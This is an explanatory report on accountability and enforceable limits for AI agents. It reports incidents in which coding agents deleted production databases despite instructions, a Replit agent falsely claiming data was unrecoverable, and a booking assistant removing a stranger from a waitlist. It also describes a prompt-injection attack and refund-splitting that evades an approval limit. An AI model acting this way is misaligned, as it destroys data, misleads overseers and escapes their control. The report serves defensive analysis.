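# Accountability and verifiable constraints for deployed AI agents

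## Agents, accountability and constraints: the basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or websites. A chatbot might draft a complaint to an airline for the customer to send, while an agent could find the booking, fill in the claim form and submit it. Companies and private users now use agents to buy goods, answer customers, change software and write to strangers. Some agents have done harm, sometimes to people who had no part in deploying them, and it has not always been clear who should answer for it. Accountability means that someone must answer for such harm. Verifiable constraints are limits on an agent that people other than its operators can check from evidence. Accountability and verifiable constraints depend on each other, because a person who cannot find out what limits an agent was under, or what it did, has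 little basis for holding anyone accountable.

### How an agent acts

There is no single agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges this and lists some common features instead: a degree of independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In the UK, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises action. An agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting, and its actions change something in the world. A service that only looks up information, even live, is not yet an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of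 agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber intelligence agency issued with five partner agencies, also uses action to distinguish agents from ordinary generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use. An agent connects that ability to other software and acts.

Most current agents have the same parts. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and what it should avoid. Whoever sets up the agent writes some of them in advance, and the user adds a request. Memory holds what happened earlier in the task or in past sessions. Tools are programs that the model can call to search the web, write to a database or make a payment. Credentials, such as passwords, access keys or a browser already logged in, give the agent access to restricted systems. The model cannot act on any of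 those systems directly. Surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, reads the model's output, carries out the tool calls in it and feeds the results back. Much of what an agent can do therefore depends on its scaffolding and credentials, whichever model it uses.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book gym classes. The scaffolding gives the model the request, the standing instructions and anything useful in memory, such as the user's preferred times. The model produces a plan, perhaps to open the booking site, find the class and reserve a place. It calls a tool, for instance a browser, and signs in with the user's login. The site's response goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces the next step. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

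In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case of this kind that went wrong. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. Judged only by the request, however, the assistant had done what it was asked to do.

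### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they do without a person. The DRCF's paper sorts AI services into five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a single request, such as summarising a document, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Decide and do everything else |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or a calendar, proposes next moves | Carry out the moves |
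| Operator | Runs a bounded workflow from end to end, such as submitting an expense claim, and copes with routine exceptions | Authorise the workflow and read the report |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work of many steps without constant prompting | Set guardrails and approve high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Keep controls such as a kill switch or a budget limit |

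In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the two highest levels as still largely theoretical. Later models have made that judgement out of date, at least in software work. The gym assistant was working at the operator level, and the harm occurred at the edge of the workflow, where the bound should have been.

The DRCF cites an earlier scheme based on the user's role rather than the agent's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" here means the person using the agent, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the DRCF's scheme. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a developer can require a person to approve each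 payment made by a very capable model but let a weak one run unattended.

IMDA also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent free to plan as it likes inside a sealed test environment has high autonomy but a very small action-space. If an agent can move money but needs approval for every transfer, its autonomy is low and its action-space is large. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage a system could do.

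### The parties

Four parties appear throughout this report. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer puts an agent to work and gives it access. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A third party is anyone affected by the agent who didn't build, deploy or instruct it. In the gym case, the user was the principal, and was also the deployer because they gave the assistant access to a booking account. The gym and the customer on the waiting list were third parties.

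When a business runs the agent, the roles fall to different parties. The DRCF describes a hypothetical large UK retailer whose customer assistant recommends products, books deliveries and starts refunds, and can place orders or issue vouchers within preset spending thresholds. The retailer is the deployer, but the principal is harder to identify, since the customer types the request and the assistant follows the retailer's policies. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that developers and deployers may steer agents towards their own interests and away from the user's, and that no standard mechanism makes them disclose the conflict. A customer may therefore believe the assistant is acting for them when it is promoting the retailer's sales.

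"Developer" can also cover more than one firm. One company may supply the model, another may build the agent product around it, and a third may deploy it. The DRCF calls this a "many hands problem", in which accountability is fragmented across these firms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility can become so diffuse that it no longer has any force.

### What accountability requires

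Accountability for an agent's act has three requirements: an outsider must be able to identify someone who answers for the act, that party must explain it, and that party must put the harm right or face a sanction for refusing. An agent can be very good at its task even when none of these requirements is met.

An agent may go unidentified because it is competent. If it uses a member's own login and navigates a booking site much as the member would, the site's records may show only that a member changed a booking. A customer who lost a place as a result could not tell that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was. Even when the agent is known, people may disagree about who is responsible for what it did. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found responsibility "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable" under current designs, and left open whether it should fall on the agent's owner, the user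 whose request triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent.

Explaining an agent's decision requires evidence. The DRCF gives the example of a customer who wants to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. The retailer can be easy to find but unable to explain the refusal if nobody kept a record of what the agent read and did. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a system for auditing harmful outcomes, adopts a division of the problem into four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm beforehand). It focuses on culpability and public accountability, on the grounds that both require evidence that somebody has to produce.

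Repair can fail even after a full explanation. The gym assistant could not reverse what it had done. A gym can restore a lost waiting-list place if it finds out in time, but not after the class has run. The question then is whether anyone owes the customer anything.

### Instructions, permissions and legal duties

Suppose the DRCF's retailer wants staff to approve any refund above £100 before it goes out. It could write that in the agent's prompt as an instruction, which holds only as far as the model follows it. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of it in a long task, or other text may override it. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes how an attacker could hide commands in a phishing email to make an email-monitoring agent download malicious software. This attack, which security specialists call prompt injection, works because the model receives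 instructions and incoming material alike as text.

The retailer could instead set the payment system to reject any larger refund that lacks a staff member's approval. This is a permission, enforced outside the model. IMDA describes similar settings for whether an agent can reach only a sandbox, the organisation's internal systems or outside services as well, and whether it can write to a database or only read from it. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a record, whatever its prompt or an attacker's email contains. But permissions do not distinguish good uses of an action from bad ones, so an account that can change bookings can also change them for bad reasons. Permissions are also harder to set for computer-use agents, which work through an ordinary screen and browser and so can do nearly anything a person could do there.

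A legal duty binds people and organisations, not software, and cannot by itself stop an agent from taking an action. The DRCF holds that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law, and the joint statement in its *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing rules also apply to personal agents. If the retailer's agent refuses a refund that consumer law guarantees, the retailer has broken the law even if the refusal was within the agent's instructions and permissions.

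Constraints also differ in whether they are stated, enforced or verifiable. The £100 refund limit is *stated* once somebody writes it down in a prompt, a company policy or a public promise. It is *enforced* when something blocks a larger refund. One method is runtime enforcement, in which software checks each action against a written policy before the action takes effect. The limit is *verifiable* when someone other than the retailer, such as a regulator, an auditor or the customer, can check from evidence whether the agent kept to it.

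Enforcement and verification can each exist without the other. The retailer may block every large refund but have only its word to offer an outsider as evidence. Or it may block nothing but keep records that it cannot alter without detection, so an outsider can prove that the agent broke the limit. The second arrangement may be more useful to a person already harmed. Regulators have started to press for this sort of evidence. The UK's data protection regulator expects organisations to keep records and capture the reasons for decisions. From this, the DRCF concludes that agents need traceable logs, with explanations that deployers can give to the people affected. A log that only the deployer can read or edit does not meet this need well.

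### Whether autonomy leaves a vacuum

One argument against blaming an "autonomous" system for a harmful act is that people choose its objectives and permissions. Organisations decide whether to deploy it, how much authority to grant it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) puts it, and the model is a component of the deployment, which the deployer owns. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now people still specify most agents' end goals and leave the system to form sub-goals and plans. If Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy is a design setting, then people also choose how autonomous an agent is. After a harmful act, the people involved may still be tempted to say that the agent did it. If others accept that, the result is an accountability vacuum, in which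 someone has suffered harm and every party can blame the software.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee. He argued that society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It argues that neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict a particular act, because the agent may depart from the prompt through misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended), invented facts, injected commands or error. More careful instructions would not close the gap because, as Chai and Railton argue, people use agents to avoid specifying every step. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to spell out each manoeuvre, so using one means giving up some control.

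The reply is right about particular acts, since probably nobody chose that an assistant should remove a stranger from a gym's waiting list, but it is much less convincing about kinds of act. When the gym case came to light, the Australian Signals Directorate pointed out that guidance published three months earlier, in May 2026, had already identified the risk of unintended behaviour, including shortcuts that technically meet an objective. A company that knows of such warnings and still gives an agent write access to other people's bookings has made a choice about risk, even if it never chose the act. That is harder to say of a private user, who may never have seen the guidance and cannot inspect the product. For private users, the developer's choices about defaults seem to matter more.

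In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who saw the AI as a main cause of harm still tended to hold its developer causally responsible. Adding a developer to the chain of events lowered participants' causal ratings of the human user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Intuitions about causes do not settle liability, but they suggest that many people will not be satisfied with blaming the agent alone.

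Knowing who is liable for an agent's actions does not explain what keeps the agent from taking a shortcut. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* accepts that deployers should be liable and objects only that liability applies after the fact. Organisations have to turn their responsibility into limits on the agent before it acts, with lighter limits for a system that can only read and stricter ones for a system that can make changes.

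### Four questions for any case

Incidents, court rulings and payment systems have little in common on the surface, but the same questions apply to each of them:

- Who answers for the agent? A name on a product is not enough if an injured person cannot connect it to the act.
- What limits was the agent under, and were they instructions, permissions or legal duties?
- Who, apart from the deployer, could check whether the agent kept to those limits, and from what evidence?
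- What redress did an injured person have, and could they get it without first having to work out for themselves that an agent was involved?

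## Deleted databases: when an agent's permissions exceed its instructions

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite written rules against destructive or unapproved changes. Each agent had access that its task did not require, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletion. Both companies recovered their data, but only because the platforms they used had kept copies.

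### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It used Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and rented storage from the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment where developers test changes away from customers, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to solve this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage. That required an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, so the agent searched for one and found it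 in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and had not known that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live production database, which contained customers' data, and its routine backups.

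On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it from disaster backups on Sunday evening, within an hour of stepping in. The article also reports that a three-month gap remains, but Railway says PocketOS has all its data back. Railway is probably right, because the gap looks like the one Crane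 described before the recovery.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In a reply that Crane called a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. As Live Science points out, such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, and an apologetic answer fits a conversation with an angry user.

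The reply quoted one of the agent's rules, which banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a cloud volume, though most people would see that its purpose did. A permission leaves less room for interpretation, because a token either can delete a volume or cannot.

### How the companies described responsibility

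Crane blamed both suppliers. The post accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails against destructive actions while relying on written instructions that the model was supposed to follow. It cites an incident in December 2025 in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse because, by design, its service allowed deletion without confirmation, gave tokens unlimited powers, and kept backups on the same volume as the data. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

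Railway accepted part of this in a post on its blog, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post explains that Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated command. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API did not. The company has since added the same delay to the API.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. Both may be partly right. Crane wanted to restrict which commands would work, while the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a command can act. A token limited to the live environment might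 still have been able to delete the live database.

Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when The Deep Dive published its article, and Anthropic had not yet answered Live Science's request for comment. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers, and PocketOS as both a deployer and a victim. Crane says little in the post about the deployer's part, although PocketOS had kept the token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway.

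The rental businesses, as third parties, could not have checked what the agent was allowed to do, and probably did not know that PocketOS used an agent. They got help from Crane's manual work and Railway's backups. Crane had contacted lawyers, but a rental business seeking compensation for a lost Saturday would presumably have had to start with PocketOS, the only company in the chain it had dealt with.

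### Replit, July 2025

The earlier case involved Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent (known as vibe coding). Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the live database on the ninth day. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

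The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025), when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings had no technical effect because Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr's team had not realised.

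Afterwards the agent's output wrongly stated that the data was unrecoverable. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring earlier versions, and its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. An agent's report is a poor basis for deciding what to do after an accident, and the PocketOS agent's report was likewise a poor explanation of that deletion.

| | PocketOS | Replit |
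|---|---|---|
| What the agent was told | Do a routine task in staging; run no destructive git commands unless asked | Make no changes without explicit permission |
| What it could do | Read a file containing a token that could delete live storage | Change and delete live data while building the app |
| The permission that made the loss possible | Deleting storage volumes | Writing to the live database |

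Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports. Within 72 hours he had announced separate test and live databases, easier restoration, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that the planning mode still did not enforce a freeze.

Replit now restricts its agent's database access rather than relying on instructions alone. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can edit the test database but has only a read-only copy of the live one. Structural changes reach the live database only when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If a user removes a whole live database, Replit can recover it for seven days.

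Publishing still carries some risk. If the agent renames a column in the test database, the live data in that column is lost unless the user confirms when publishing that the column was renamed. A user who cannot program may not understand the question. The restriction is also hard to verify from outside, since customers of an app built on Replit have only Replit's documentation to rely on.

### Safeguards outside the model

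The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion (CISA, 2026). The partners were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is not legally binding. Its central recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

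Most of its detailed advice develops the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply this to which resources an agent can reach, what it can do with them and for how long. A token that followed the principle would have allowed only changes to PocketOS's web addresses, and only until that job was done. The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and systems to check its authority at every request. The PocketOS agent instead used a token that Crane had created for other work, so Railway's API handled the request as if it were one of Crane's.

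The guidance illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Read-only access to the logs would have prevented the deletion.

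*Short-lived credentials* limit the damage when an agent finds a key nobody meant it to use. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job ends. If Crane's token had expired after the web addresses were set up, it would not have worked when the agent found it. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's computer. The post's claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" there because it has a fixed set of tools seems too strong. The PocketOS agent did its damage by bypassing Railway's safer routes, and another agent could do the same if it found an old token.

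*Separating test and live systems* would have protected SaaStr's data even if the agent had ignored every warning. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token also worked in the live one. Separation therefore has to cover credentials as well as data.

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Crane adds that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself. Crane's suggestions include a text message, an email and typing the volume's name, but typing the name would be weak protection because an agent can do it as easily as a person can.

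Delaying permanent deletion can provide some of the same protection without requiring anyone to approve each deletion in advance. Under Railway's new rule, a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours. That would probably have been long enough for PocketOS to recover its data, since its founder contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less if an agent deleted old records that nobody looked for until the following month.

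*Backups* protect data only if the agent cannot delete them too. PocketOS's routine backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but according to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway recovered the data from copies it kept elsewhere for disasters such as a fire at a data centre. A company that wants the same protection by design needs a copy stored elsewhere, under credentials its agents cannot find.

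The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in the agencies' central recommendation. A routine job in a test environment looks low-risk, and a company following the guidance might well have approved it. The danger came from a token the agent could access, so an organisation has to assess everything an agent could access, including files it has no reason to open.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

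One objection to these restrictions is that an agent is useful because it can deal with obstacles nobody foresaw. If staff have to list every permitted action in advance and approve every risky step, they may save little time over doing the work themselves. SaaStr says the tension between autonomy and security is unresolved, and suggests that letting people without technical training launch software on their own may remain suitable only for certain uses.

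Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could reduce or drop a repetitive, low-value process before giving it to an agent.

The two deletions give the objection little support, however. Changing a web address does not require permission to delete storage, and an agent does not need to write to a live database during a freeze. The agents could have done their assigned work without those permissions. Restricting permissions mainly creates work for the people who have to set them. A small company may have no security specialist, and Crane did not know what the token could do. Safe defaults from platforms such as Railway and Replit would probably help such a company more than another list of recommendations.

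When a task calls for freedom, the agent can work on a copy. *StateFork* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, presents two open-source systems that copy and restore an agent's whole working environment, including its database. An agent repairing a broken web application could try a risky fix in one copy and return to an earlier state if the fix failed. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* similarly describes saved versions of a project that include its code, database contents and agent memory, and that a user can restore with one click. In IMDA's terms, an agent working on a copy keeps its autonomy but has a small action-space.

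Copies cannot undo effects elsewhere, such as a payment, a sent email or a deletion on another company's servers. Restoring the computer that ran the PocketOS agent would not have brought back the volume at Railway. The objection is therefore strongest for work that has to happen on live systems, for example during an outage, when waiting for approval may prolong the damage. For such work, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation extends an agent's access as its performance justifies and withdraws access after failures. That is sensible for common tasks, which give the organisation plenty of performance to judge. It is less reassuring for rare and destructive actions, because an agent may complete hundreds of routine jobs without facing the circumstances in which it would delete a database.

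## Software that checks each action before it runs

A read-only connection or a narrow token blocks a whole class of actions, which is too coarse for a shop that wants its customer-service agent to pay some refunds and not others. With runtime enforcement, a program checks each action before it runs and can allow or block it based on its details and sometimes on what the agent did earlier.

Suppose an online shop sets its agent three limits. The agent may refund only late orders, needs a person's approval to pay more than £50, and may pay no more than £200 a day. The shop puts these limits in a program between the agent and the payment system rather than in the agent's prompt.

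### From proposal to decision

The agent proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some values, such as "refund" with an order number and £45. The checker intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system. It looks up the facts that the policy mentions, in this case the order's delivery date and the total already refunded that day, and compares them with the rules. Then it allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a member of staff.

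*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one such checker and explains why tool calls are a good place for it. An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, and a tool call has a fixed structure, unlike the free text that a model reasons in. A program can compare £45 with £50 without interpreting any language. It also gives the same answer every time, which a model may not.

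Progent's main example is a prompt injection attack. A user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from a colleague, Alice. The list calls for a summary of the latest emails in the user's inbox, which the agent should then share on Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and the model obeys it by proposing a call to the email-sending tool. Progent blocks the call because no rule in the policy allows that tool for this task, and the model cannot override the block. Progent returns an error message with the reason, and the agent then posts the summary as planned.

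Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a forgotten rule inconveniences the user but does not let extra calls through. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to failures of its checker, AgenticRei, which denies the action if it times out or hits an internal error.

### What a guarantee depends on

The shop can rely on its limits only if the policy is precise. "Late" could mean later than the date on the order page or later than a revised date that the shop emailed afterwards, so the program needs a single definition. Actions need precise definitions too. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send a message.

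A precise policy is useless if the agent can bypass it. Complete mediation requires every consequential action to pass through the check. The idea comes from security principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, and Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends it from each access to a file or record to each step of an agent's work. Railway's service did not meet this condition when PocketOS lost its database, because it delayed deletions made through the dashboard but not those made through the API. The shop's agent might also have a way around the check, such as a tool that issues vouchers or a browser already logged in to the payment company's website.

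Complete mediation, or checking every action, can be hard to achieve on a finished product. Progent has a version that lets ordinary users route an existing agent's traffic through it without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this version cannot check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never leave the agent. Developers can cover them by adding Progent to the agent's code. Neither version handles agents that work by clicking on a screen, because the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

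The checker also needs true data. If the agent fills in the field that marks an order as late, and does so because the customer said so, then the program is only checking the customer's word. The shop should take the date from the courier's records instead. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express this as an inequality:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(facts wrong) + Pr(unsafe action allowed, given that the facts are right)

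A proof about the checker's logic can reduce the last term to zero, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the facts are wrong. That chance depends on labels, databases and classifiers that other people maintain.

Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the checker. Schneider calls this isolation, and it covers both the checker's rules and any running totals it keeps. Isolation fails if, for example, a coding agent can edit the file that contains its own limits. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a checker, AgentBound, that runs as a separate service and treats the software around the agent as untrusted. Its guarantee still assumes that nobody steals the service's signing keys, so whoever runs the service has to be trustworthy.

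### Five refunds

One day the shop's agent proposes five refunds, all for orders that arrived late.

| Proposed refund | Within £50? | Day's total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £45 | Yes | £45 | Pay |
| £48 | Yes | £93 | Pay |
| £49 | Yes | £142 | Pay |
| £47 | Yes | £189 | Pay |
| £30 | Yes | £219 | Block |

The checker correctly blocked the fifth refund because it would have brought the total to £219. An outsider with trustworthy records could confirm that the agent kept to all three limits. But no one at the shop approved any of the £189 that the agent refunded.

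The rules don't check whether the five payments were for the same order. If five customers each had a late parcel, the agent probably did what the shop wanted. If one customer claimed £219 for a single order and the agent split the claim into five payments, it defeated the purpose of the £50 limit, which was to have a person look at large refunds. The table would be the same in both cases. The shop could fix this by applying the £50 limit to the total refunded on each order instead of to each payment. The second payment on the £219 claim would then have gone to staff, because it would have brought the order's total to £93.

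Anyone with the rule and the facts can verify that an agent followed the rule by doing some arithmetic, but judging whether the rule was right depends on what the shop was trying to achieve and what it owes its customers. The daily cap might also be wrong for the customer. If the fifth customer has a legal right to the £30, a block without escalation leaves that customer to find someone at the shop who can help.

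Kaul and colleagues point out that a refund can be within the agent's authorised limit and still need a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or fall in a period when the business has suspended refunds. AgentBound therefore combines the agent's permissions with rules written by its owner and by the site where it acts. It permits, reviews or denies each action, and if the permissions and rules give different results, it applies the strictest. This would catch more bad refunds, but only those covered by a rule.

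A rule can also be wrong by accident. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial of an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A check that the agent had applied its rules as configured would presumably have found nothing wrong. A simulation exposed the error before the agent went live. Tuan and Sanyal note that Vietnamese law would have held the bank, not the supplier, liable for a missed match.

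Even a correct rule can fail when two checks run at the same time. Suppose the day's total is £142 when two copies of the agent simultaneously propose refunds of £47 and £30. Each check reads £142, so one calculates a new total of £189 and the other £172. Both refunds go out, bringing the actual total to £219. To prevent this, the checker has to read the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step. Tripathi and colleagues require the same of an agent that hands work to several others at once, since each of them could otherwise spend the same remaining budget.

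### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The refund limits are easy to enforce because a monitor can check them using only what has happened so far. Many reasonable rules can't be checked that way. Schneider worked out in 2000 which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done in other circumstances.

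Schneider represents each run of a program as a sequence of steps, which may be endless. A policy that a monitor of this kind can enforce must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs.
- If a finite sequence of steps breaks the policy, nothing that follows can repair it. In symbols, if τ is unacceptable, then τ followed by any σ is unacceptable too.
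- Any run that breaks the policy has already broken it after some finite number of steps.

The middle condition matters because a program may stop at any moment. If a monitor allowed a bad sequence because later steps could correct it, the program might stop before those steps ran.

Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. The shop's daily cap is a safety property. Refunds of £45, £48, £49, £47 and £30 would together break the cap, and no later action could change that. Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

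The monitor can be very simple. Schneider describes it as an automaton, a machine with states and rules for moving between them. For the ban on sending messages after reading a file, it needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no rule for "send", so an attempt to send halts the program. For the daily cap, the state is the day's total, and no rule allows a move to a total above £200.

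#### "Eventually refund"

Now suppose the shop promises that every customer whose order never arrives will eventually get a refund. A week or even a year without a refund does not break the promise, because the shop could still pay the next day. No finite record can show a violation, so the promise is not a safety property.

Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. After a customer pays, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. Similarly, a monitor that blocks an agent's wrong refunds cannot produce a refund that the agent never proposes.

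A deadline only partly solves this problem. If the shop promises a refund within 14 days, an auditor or a customer can point to an unpaid refund on day 15 as a definite violation, so the promise is now a safety property. But the monitor still cannot prevent the violation, because halting the agent on day 14 does not stop time from passing. Schneider gives this as a reason some safety properties are also unenforceable.

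Software that can act as well as block could, for instance, issue the overdue refund itself on day 13. It would then need authority to spend the shop's money, and its mistakes would cost money too.

#### Rules about information

Suppose the shop's agent must not reveal to customers whether the fraud team has flagged their accounts. It tells one customer that a refund will take five days. If customers without a flag are always told "three days", that answer reveals the flag, even though it doesn't mention fraud. Whether information leaked depends on what the agent would have told other people, which isn't in the record of a single conversation. Rules about information flow therefore fail Schneider's first condition.

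In practice, a monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages to customers once the agent has opened the fraud file. This also stops the agent from sending the customer a harmless delivery update. Tallam recommends rules of this kind, under which reading confidential material can rule out sending anything outside the company later in the session. To enforce them, the checker must keep a record of the session, which many existing policy engines don't do.

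#### "Do not mislead"

A ban on misleading customers is hard to enforce for another reason. It might well count as a safety property, because an agent misleads someone at a particular moment, when it sends a message, but nobody has a precise test for "misleading" that a program could apply. A checker could compare any delivery date in a message with the courier's records and block the message if they differ. That would catch some false statements, but it would miss a truthful statement that most refunds arrive within three days, sent to a customer whose bank always takes ten.

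Most runtime checkers avoid the problem by not checking the text an agent writes. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not handle attacks that change only this text. It also does not stop an attacker from persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product over another when the user's task allows either purchase. Much of the possible harm from an agent that advises customers is of these two kinds.

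### Languages for the rules

Researchers have built several systems that put these ideas into practice for AI agents, and they differ first in what their rules can express.

Amazon Web Services released Cedar, a general language for access rules, as open source. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular party on a particular resource, with conditions introduced by "when" and "unless". The shop could permit its agent to refund an order when it is late and the amount is at most £50. Before the rules go into use, a validator checks that every item they mention exists in the application. This would catch a misspelt field name, but not a limit of £500 that should have been £50.

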